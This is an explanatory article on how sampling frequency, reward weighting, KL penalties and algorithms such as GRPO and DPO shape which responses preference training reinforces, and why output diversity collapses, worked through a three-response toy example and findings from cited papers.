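# How sampling and reward weighting shape which model outputs preference training reinforces

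## How probability and reward meet in a training update

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, when the model can already continue text and usually follow instructions. The model produces responses to prompts, people or programs judge the responses, and an algorithm changes the model so that it gives the better ones more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which ChatGPT popularized. A newer form replaces the human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and mostly keeps the same algorithms. Models trained in these ways tend to give better but less varied answers. To see why variety might shrink and which responses gain from training, one has to follow a response's reward and the probability it already had through the arithmetic of a single update.

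### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). These products get small quickly. A response of 200 tokens, each with a 98% chance, has a probability under 2%. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

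A toy case makes the later arithmetic easy to check. Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a maths question:

- A, the usual correct solution, has probability 0.6 and earns reward 1.
- B, an unusual correct solution, has probability 0.1 and also earns reward 1.
- C, a common mistake, has probability 0.3 and earns reward 0.

Real prompts have astronomically many possible responses, so it helps to think of each letter as a family of responses with the same content.

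Temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, changes these odds without any training. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favour whatever was already likely. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 60%, 10% and 30% into roughly 78%, 2% and 20%. Comparisons of variety between models therefore need the same temperature. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled all 13 of their models at 0.6 for this reason, although the recommended value for the untuned model was 1.0.

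### Where rewards come from

Human raters usually compare responses instead of grading them. They see two and pick the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer response 1 to response 2 is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, it has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Only the gap matters, because adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the odds. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Once trained, it can score responses that no rater has seen.

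Automatic checks are cruder than reward models but harder to exploit. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) used three: a program that compares a numerical answer with the known answer, a small model that judges whether a longer answer matches a reference, and unit tests for code. Each returns 1 or 0, so it cannot distinguish A from B, whereas a reward model can and may well score one higher.

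### The policy gradient

The simplest training goal is to maximise the average reward, J, which is the sum over all responses y of π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the response's probability under the policy and r(y) its reward. An optimiser needs the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that J rises fastest. Differentiating gives a sum of r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), the sum becomes

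∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The factor π(y) makes this an average over responses drawn from the policy, so the algorithm can estimate it from a sample instead of enumerating every response. It multiplies each sampled response's reward by the gradient of that response's log probability and takes the mean.

Raw rewards make a noisy signal, and practical methods subtract a baseline, typically an average reward. What remains is the advantage: a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses in the comparison. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient as it was. The usual form of the policy gradient is then

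∇J = average over sampled y of [ advantage(y) × ∇log π(y) ].

A positive advantage makes a response more probable and a negative one makes it less so.

Response probability affects the update through sampling and does not appear inside the brackets of this last formula. In the toy case the average reward is 0.7, so A and B both have an advantage of +0.3 and C has −0.7. Each time the model produces B, the algorithm multiplies B's gradient by the same +0.3 it uses for A. But in a hundred samples A turns up about sixty times and B about ten. If each response had its own logit, the expected push on that logit would be the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.18 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.21 for C. The expected push on A is therefore six times that on B, even though their rewards are equal.

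All of this assumes on-policy sampling, in which the responses come from the current policy. In practice, the algorithm often takes several steps on one batch, and the policy changes slightly along the way. Common methods correct for this change with the ratio of new to old probability, and clip that ratio to keep any single batch from moving the policy too far.

### GRPO: scoring a response against its group

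Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the method behind much of the recent work on reasoning models. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the algorithm samples a group of G responses, scores them all, and computes

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods train, which saves a good deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common elsewhere.

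If every response in the group earns the same reward, each one equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no update at all. That holds whether all the answers are right or all are wrong. Only a mixed group, one whose responses do not all earn the same reward, moves the model. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version. With k correct responses out of G, the update equals

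(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (mean gradient of correct responses − mean gradient of incorrect ones),

where each response's gradient is that of its log probability. The first factor is the group's standard deviation. It is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group.

If the model answers correctly with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is about 6% on the toy question, where p = 0.7, and about 66% on a question the model solves 5% of the time. Across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, a well-known variant, discards unanimous groups and samples more. A mixed group can still miss a particular good response. On the toy question, 43% of groups of eight contain no copy of B.

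Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and people disagree about whether to do it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the division biases training toward questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and proposes a variant without it, Dr. GRPO. Evenly split groups produce the largest updates with or without the division, but the division gives lopsided groups more weight relative to them. With it, a group of eight containing one correct answer gets an update factor of 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split. Without it, the factors are 0.11 and 0.25. Lambert points out that a hard question on which only one sample succeeds may be the one worth learning from, and Dr. GRPO gives it less weight.

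*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also criticizes a second division in GRPO, by the length of each response. This division makes the penalty per token smaller in long wrong answers and the reinforcement per token larger in short right ones, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer and its right answers shorter. Two responses with equal reward can therefore get different weights per token for a reason unrelated to their quality or probability.

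### The KL penalty

Most RLHF objectives also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by β, which sets the penalty's strength. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/πref(y)) over responses sampled from the policy.

In the toy case, with the original model as reference, a policy that always gave A would have a divergence of log(1/0.6), about 0.51. One that always gave B would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.30. Both would get full reward, but the penalty for always giving the rarer B would be over four times as large. How much this matters depends on β, which multiplies the divergence. At the 0.04 used for *DeepSeekMath*, the penalties are about 0.02 and 0.09, against a reward of 1.

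*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it is meant to preserve variety. The first purpose mostly stops applying when an automatic check supplies the reward, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has moved. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty for this reason, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects turn it off entirely. Any explanation that attributes lost variety to the KL penalty has to account for these runs without it.

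The penalty used in code also differs from the one defined on paper. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so implementations estimate the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient, depending on the estimator and on where it enters the calculation. The version common in GRPO code, which adds the estimate directly to the loss, gives a biased gradient. A run with such a penalty therefore does not quite optimise its stated objective, and a theorem about that objective's target distribution (the distribution that perfect optimisation would reach) applies to the run only approximately.

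### DPO: learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It works on a fixed dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred response w and a rejected response l. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known formula for the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty, rearrange it to express reward in terms of probabilities, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The implicit reward of a response is then

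r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/πref(y)),

and the loss for one pair is

−log sigmoid( r̂(w) − r̂(l) ),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Lowering the loss means widening the gap between the two implicit rewards. Since only the gap counts, the loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement. A training step on the pair moves the parameters in the direction

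β × sigmoid( r̂(l) − r̂(w) ) × [ ∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l) ].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front gives this update more weight the more wrongly the model ranks the pair. The weight is 0.88 if the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 if the preferred response's is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

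The weight depends on the probabilities of the two responses only relative to the reference model. At the first step, the policy and reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight one half. Pairs in which A is preferred to C therefore count the same as pairs in which B is preferred to C, and if each response had its own logit, the second kind of pair would raise B's logit exactly as much as the first raises A's. This differs from the policy gradient, but it applies only once a pair is in the dataset. The standard recipe draws both responses from the reference model. Two random draws from the toy model give an A and a C 36% of the time, but a B and a C only 6% of the time, so the factor of six reappears in the composition of the data. Pairs from another source would reflect that source's frequencies instead.

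### Measuring variety

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few responses and others of similar quality become rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the term to generative adversarial networks, image generators that often produced only a few of the kinds of picture in their training data. Because the definition covers only the loss of responses of similar quality, removing B counts as mode collapse, while removing C improves the model.

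A common indirect measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Hübotter and colleagues describe it as the performance ceiling with k attempts. It falls when a model loses its only way of reaching a correct answer. But a model that always gives A scores perfectly on the toy question, so pass@k does not detect the loss of B.

Direct measures compare the texts of several responses to one prompt:

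- Distinct n-grams: the number of different short word sequences in the responses, which captures variety of wording. Karouzos and colleagues average over sequences of one to five words and correct for the number expected by chance.
- Embedding distance: a separate model turns each response into a vector, and the score is the average distance between pairs. It captures variety of meaning, with 0 for complete collapse.
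- Effective number of distinct outputs, or Vendi score: a figure computed from the similarities between all the responses. It is 1 if they are identical and equals the number of responses if they have nothing in common. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cautions that its value depends on the embedding model, so comparisons should keep to one.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure related to the last one. It groups functionally equivalent responses into classes and divides the number of classes by the number of samples.

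These measures can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that one fully trained model had an n-gram score of 0.80, up from 0.23 in the untuned model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. A claim that training "reduces diversity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

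Measured variety also depends on whether wrong answers count. Karouzos and colleagues measure it both over all responses and over only the correct ones. The table gives both measures for four policies on the toy question, treating A, B and C as completely dissimilar.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | Effective number, all responses | Effective number, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
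| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 1.51 |
| C removed, A and B in their old ratio | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Only A left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second row loses almost one effective response by the first count and none by the second.

### What should happen to B?

The last three policies in the table all earn the maximum reward, so something other than average reward must determine B's share of the probability. Researchers disagree about what it is. One explanation is that the training objective, which combines reward with a KL penalty, fixes how much probability B would have after perfect optimisation. A second, which Sinha and colleagues defend, is that sampling gives A six times as much reinforcement as B for the same reward, and A's lead grows as training continues. A third is that the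 toy case should not give B a reward of 1, because raters and reward models tend to score an unusual answer lower than a familiar one even when it is just as good.

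## The view that the training objective itself favours a few responses

One possible explanation for B's share of the probability is where training would end, regardless of how it proceeds. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that under common settings, a policy that perfectly maximised reward minus the KL penalty often would not give varied responses, even with unlimited computing power and good data. If so, a better optimiser won't restore variety, because a model that gives few responses may already be close to the optimum its developers specified.

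### Deriving the target distribution

The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/πref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (πref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The values of πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution,

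π\*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π\*. π\* is the target distribution, and the derivation of DPO starts from its formula. The rewritten objective holds for every policy during training, so each exact gradient step on J also reduces the divergence from π\*.

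Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, but it cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's. GX-Chen and colleagues build their case on the resulting formula:

log( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = log( πref(y₁)/πref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

The first term on the right measures how much the reference model already favoured one response over the other. The second is the difference in their rewards, multiplied by 1/β.

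### Small gaps in reward become enormous gaps in probability

If two responses are equally likely in the reference model, the ratio of their target probabilities is exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 0.1 and β at 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the ratio is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score. A difference of 0.1 may be mostly noise, but the target distribution still puts nearly all of the pair's probability on the higher-scoring text.

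Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* how the objective amplifies a majority preference among raters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% to 20% split corresponds to a reward gap of log 4. Dividing that gap by β = 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, or over a million to one, so the target gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51% to 49% split becomes about 98% to 2%. A rater's slight preference between two synonyms can therefore help remove one of them almost entirely.

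Some of this sharpening is useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. Where it is, favouring the majority filters out mistakes, as a vote would. But the formula favours the majority in the same way where raters' tastes really differ.

### Equal gaps leave the old ratio in place

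An automatic check gives any two correct answers the same reward, so the second term is zero and their ratio in the target is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The targets for the three-response example are as follows.

| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0) | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 to 1 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 6 to 1 |
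| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.00002 | 6 to 1 |

Weakening the penalty gets rid of C and does nothing to bring B level with A.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy policy that chose among 100 tokens. They started it from a uniform distribution, so every token was equally likely to be sampled at first and the only imbalance came from the reference model. After training, the policy never favoured a correct answer that was rare in the reference model over an equally rewarded common one. This is good evidence that the reference model can create an imbalance by itself, at least where the policy is simple enough to train to convergence.

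To become as likely as A, B would have to earn β log 6 more reward, which is about 0.18 at β = 0.1. The paper's example with unequal rewards confirms this kind of calculation. One response had reward 0.75 and the other, much rarer in the reference model, had reward 1. According to the formula, the preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. The paper's proposed remedy is a reward correction called MARA, which gives good but rare responses the extra reward they need to become as likely as good common ones.

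### Why a forward KL penalty does not solve the problem

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), averages over the policy's own responses and penalizes the policy for producing responses that are rare under p. Forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), averages over responses from p and penalizes the policy for leaving out responses that are common under p. Textbooks illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve over one hump, so reverse KL is called "mode-seeking". Minimizing forward KL spreads the curve across both humps, so forward KL is called "mass-covering".

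Standard RLHF uses reverse KL, whose "mode-seeking" label makes it an easy explanation when outputs lose variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes GRPO's loss of variety to mode-seeking and proposes an approximation to forward KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* likewise argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues have two objections. The textbook picture depends on a curve that is too simple to fit both humps. A policy flexible enough to match the whole distribution can bring either divergence to zero, and it does so at the same point. The second objection is that reversing the penalty changes the target. If developers penalize KL(πref ‖ π), and the reference model can already produce some of the highest-reward responses, the optimum is

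π\*fwd(y) = β πref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. For equal rewards the denominators are equal, and the reference ratio survives again. At β = 0.1 the three-response example comes out at A 0.833, B 0.139 and C 0.028. Compared with the reverse penalty, the forward one preserves over a thousand times as much of the wrong answer and leaves B at a sixth of A.

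They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence towards any fixed target. Adding a forward penalty against the reference model therefore differs from fitting the policy to a chosen target with forward KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* does the latter, with a target built from the rewards of a sampled group, so the objection to forward penalties doesn't refute it.

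The first objection also has a weakness, because it assumes a flexible policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example where the policy is not flexible enough. Responses were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy's last token could depend only on the middle one, so the policy could not represent the target, which spreads over all nine correct sequences. When trained with a reverse KL penalty at β = 0.1, the policy put 97% of its probability on one sequence, which repeated the same token three times. Dymetman then used forward KL to fit the same kind of policy to the reference model's distribution over correct sequences. This policy's outputs stayed varied, but only about 39% were correct, against 35% before training.

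The direction of the divergence therefore matters when a policy cannot match its target, and trying to cover all of the target's responses can lose most of the gain in accuracy. Some simple checks define targets that no standard language model can match exactly. It is less clear how much this limits large models in practice, and Dymetman calls the collapse a qualitative prediction.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

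On questions of opinion, the reference model's initial probabilities also pull the trained model away from the proportions in which raters prefer each answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes those proportions as the standard, so if 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% the other, the model should give them at those rates. The target distribution at β = 1 instead multiplies the raters' proportions by the reference model's. If the reference model favours the less popular answer by 99 to 1, the trained model will still give that answer about 98% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model's near-certainty eliminates the minority preference. They show that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove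 the bias.

To see how often reference models are this lopsided, they sampled pairs of responses from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For most prompts, one response was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. This weakens the evidence, because length alone can make one text a million times more probable than another, even when the model expresses the two texts' opinions about equally often across all possible wordings.

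Their remedy drops the reference model and adds −log π(y) to each response's reward. Averaged over the policy's responses, this term is the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. To derive it, they required the optimum to be proportional to exp(r(y)) for any rewards, wrote this requirement as a differential equation, and showed that its only solutions are −log π(y) plus terms that don't affect the optimum. In the three-response example, the matching policy would give A and B 42% each and C 16%. Giving a known mistake 16% is clearly wrong in mathematics, and Xiao and colleagues propose matching only for questions without a single correct answer.

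Without a reference model, nothing keeps the policy's text readable. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text's tokens are) of 2,344, against about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses that the reference model gives at least a threshold probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This version brought the models' preferences between pairs of responses closer to the reward model's, cutting the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. It did not clearly make responses more varied. On Llama-2-7B, the measured entropy was lower than with ordinary RLHF at nearly every setting, and responses became much longer.

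Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately. The penalty is a cross-entropy term, which keeps responses probable under the reference model, minus an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability across responses. Ordinary training gives both terms the weight β. If entropy has its own weight α, the target becomes proportional to πref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α). When α is twice β, the ratio of A to B falls from 6 to about 2.4. They found that a moderate α worked best, because quality declined when α was large.

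### Heavy concentration is not the same as a single survivor

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, using the same formula that GX-Chen and colleagues use to argue that the penalty causes it. An exponential is never zero, so any response the reference model can give keeps some probability in the target. The two results are compatible because "collapse" in the proof means that responses disappear altogether, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution varied only if all high-reward responses have high probability. A guarantee of non-zero probability is of little use when sampling, since at β = 0.1, C would turn up only about once in 51,000 samples.

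The definition GX-Chen and colleagues use is also strict in that a policy can fail it without losing any good response. In the three-response example, B's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.143, and the effective number of correct responses stays at 1.51. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they say that weak penalties and equal rewards tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region, "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". With equal rewards, that is true only if the reference model had already concentrated its correct answers there. The paper's title fits reward models, which give unequal scores, much better than it fits automatic checks.

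The target distribution preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so it can't be the whole explanation when such answers disappear during training. This happened in nearly all the ordinary runs of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

The objective does little to enforce that ratio when β is small. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. At exactly zero there is no unique optimum, so runs without a KL penalty have no target that fixes B's share. Even at β = 0.001, the three-response objective is only about 0.00015 higher for a policy that keeps A and B at 6 to 1 than for one that always gives A. Ordinary sampling noise could easily outweigh a difference that small. Collapse can also happen without noise. Dymetman also gave the small policy enough flexibility to represent the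 target and trained it with exact gradients, and it still collapsed when β was small.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the ratio between them should stay the same at each step, as well as over the whole run. Real updates use a finite sample, and the errors accumulate because each step samples from the policy that the last one produced. When every response earns reward 1, there is nothing to learn and the average update is zero, yet expected entropy falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. They also observed entropy falling when every response earned −1, even though this penalizes common responses most often.

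The theory describes DPO less well. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's optimum tends to a single response as the penalty shrinks, provided the data record how often raters prefer each response. In the paper's test with three responses whose true shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO converged on the first alone. But many real datasets contain only one comparison per prompt, which makes the preferred response look certain to win. The optimum of DPO's loss then doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the strength of the penalty. If a DPO-trained model still resembles its reference model, that is because of early stopping and other limits on training.

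It is also debatable whether the KL penalty causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues conclude that it does, because they compare the trained model with the proportions of raters' preferences. Sinha and colleagues compare it with what happens without a penalty, and conclude that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it. When rewards are unequal, the ratio formula supports this conclusion, since a larger β shrinks the effect of any reward gap. When rewards are equal, the penalty keeps B only a sixth as likely as A, but it is also the only part of the objective that stops B from becoming even less likely.

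## The view that frequently sampled responses are reinforced more

The second explanation for B's small share concerns the update rather than the objective. A common response gets more reinforcement than a rare one with the same reward, so it becomes more common and gets a still larger share of the next update. Sinha and colleagues argue that this feedback makes collapse inevitable whenever training maximises average reward.

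### Probability multiplies its own update

Suppose each response i has its own logit, zᵢ, which training can change freely. Raising zᵢ slightly raises the log probability of response i by (1 − pᵢ) times the change, and lowers that of every other response by pᵢ times the change. Each response counts in the average as often as the model samples it, so the gradient of average reward on zᵢ is

pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σ pₖrₖ = pᵢ(rᵢ − average reward) = pᵢaᵢ,

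where aᵢ is the advantage. The log ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, it therefore changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The factor pᵢ is not an estimation error, because raising A's probability by 1% of its current value adds six times as much to the average reward as doing the same for B. The steepest way to raise the average is therefore mainly to make A more likely.

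In the three-response example, B's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.03, but B's probability falls. A response gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate for all the responses, which here is 0.048. Solving the equations gives the path below. In one unit of time, a logit rising at a rate of 1 increases by 1. The last column gives B's probability under a different optimiser, the natural policy gradient, when C has fallen equally far.

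| Time | A | B | C | A to B | B under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 6 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.784 | 0.084 | 0.132 | 9 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.912 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 18 | 0.138 |
| 59 | 0.963 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 34 | 0.142 |
| 345 | 0.987 | 0.012 | 0.0015 | 84 | 0.143 |

By time 59, B has lost nearly three quarters of its probability, although it earned full reward every time the model produced it. Average reward has risen from 0.7 to 0.991, so a developer watching the reward curve would see the improvement but not B's decline.

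### The drift slows as errors disappear

The correct answers A and B have the same advantage, which in this example equals the probability of C, so the log of the ratio of A to B grows at a rate of p(C) × (p(A) − p(B)). This rate falls towards zero as C disappears, whereas the exponential divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe would require a steady rate. In the later rows of the table, the ratio of A to B roughly doubles each time training time quadruples.

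B's probability tends to zero if training never stops, but only about as fast as the square root of C's probability. A run that ends with 1% errors would leave B at about 3%.

The same formula shows that exact gradients cannot separate A and B once the wrong answers are gone. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that any policy that gives only correct answers is a stationary point of average reward, however it divides its probability among them. A and B separate while training is removing C, and they separate more the longer that takes. If the model had started with the same 6-to-1 ratio but only a 7% chance of solving the question, B's probability would have fallen to about 0.005 by the time errors fell below 1%, compared with 0.028 in the table.

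GRPO divides all the advantages on a question by the same standard deviation, so with exact gradients the policy passes through the same mixtures of A, B and C as it would without the division, only faster towards the end.

### The result depends on the optimiser

Sinha and colleagues also call the collapse "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm", but the natural policy gradient is a counterexample. The plain gradient is the direction of steepest improvement when the size of a step is measured by the change in the logits, while the natural gradient uses the change in the policy's distribution instead. It is the plain gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. With free logits, multiplying the list of advantages by the Fisher matrix gives exactly the plain gradient, pᵢaᵢ, so multiplying by the inverse removes the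 factor pᵢ and each logit moves at a rate of aᵢ.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the update in closed form. When each response earns one final reward, each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(step size × its reward), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. A and B earn the same reward, so they get the same factor at every step. Their ratio therefore stays at 6 to 1, and B ends near 0.143.

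Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that a log ratio changes in proportion to the difference in rewards. This is true of the natural gradient, but their theorem concerns the plain gradient. Under the natural gradient, A and C would diverge exponentially, while A and B would not diverge.

The claim that the theorem holds regardless of a KL penalty needs a similar correction, since adding a penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, each response's reward becomes r − β log(π/πref), which favours responses whose probability has fallen furthest below its value under the reference model. Suppose a developer turns on a penalty of β = 0.1 when A is at 0.912 and B at 0.052. B's advantage is then six times A's, but A is about eighteen times as likely, so A's logit still rises three times as fast and the ratio of A's probability to B's keeps growing. The penalty eventually brings the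 ratio back to 6 to 1, but slowly, because B's small probability also scales down the penalty's effect on B's logit.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that this delay can be exponentially long, using a task they construct in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Training uses exact gradients and free logits, with a KL penalty of any strength or none. Average reward rises throughout, but before the policy becomes near-optimal, the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty has a significant effect only once the probability is already tiny.

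Their theorem counts all the best responses together, so it covers a best response that loses probability to inferior ones but not B's loss to an equally good one, though the cause is the same. If A's reward were 0.9 and B's still 1, B would have the higher advantage, but its logit would initially rise at a rate of 0.036 and A's at 0.156, and B's probability would fall at first. Huang, Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy. If each stage of this training reached its optimum, it would multiply probabilities by the same exponential factors as the natural gradient.

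Real training differs from both idealisations. Language models don't have a separate logit for each response, so reinforcing A may also raise B if the two share steps. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each parameter's update using its recent gradients, which is different from dividing by response probability. The three-response table therefore shows what effect the feedback can have, but not how much of that effect remains in a large model.

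### Experiments that separate frequency from reward

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) studies training in which hints make the model produce correct answers more often. If the algorithm treats these answers as samples drawn without hints, the average update is the same as if each answer's reward were multiplied by its probability with hints divided by its probability without them. In the paper's example, two correct answers have probabilities 0.01 and 0.04 without hints, and 0.10 and 0.02 with them. The checker gives both a reward of 1, but training proceeds as if the rewards were 10 and 0.5.

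In a small simulated task, some strings earned a reward of 0.5 and others earned 1. A sampling scheme that favoured the 0.5 strings gave them an effective reward of 2.15, against 0.46 for the others, and the policy got stuck at a reward of 0.5. With the correct gradient, the policy went on to produce the strings worth 1. Since the true rewards were the same in both runs, the difference must come from sampling frequency.

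Sinha and colleagues provide a test with equal rewards. An agent moved through a grid to one of two endpoints, with 35 different paths to the first and 7 to the second. Under GRPO, the agent reached both endpoints early in training but ended up choosing the first nearly 100% of the time. The runs included an entropy bonus, which could favour the endpoint with more paths. But if the agent took all 42 paths equally often, it would reach the first endpoint only 83% of the time, so the bonus doesn't explain why it almost stopped choosing the second.

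Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, compared policy gradients with Q-learning, which lacks the feedback between sampling and reinforcement. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 nodes. With a policy gradient and no KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples fell until only one was left for each pair. Q-learning trains each logit towards an estimate of how good the next step is. Trying a step more often moves its logit to that value sooner but doesn't change the value. Q-learning kept several routes at comparable training accuracy. However, it needed a reward for each step and failed almost completely with a single reward for the finished route, so this comparison changed the reward signal as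 well as the algorithm.

### What happens to a good response that the group misses

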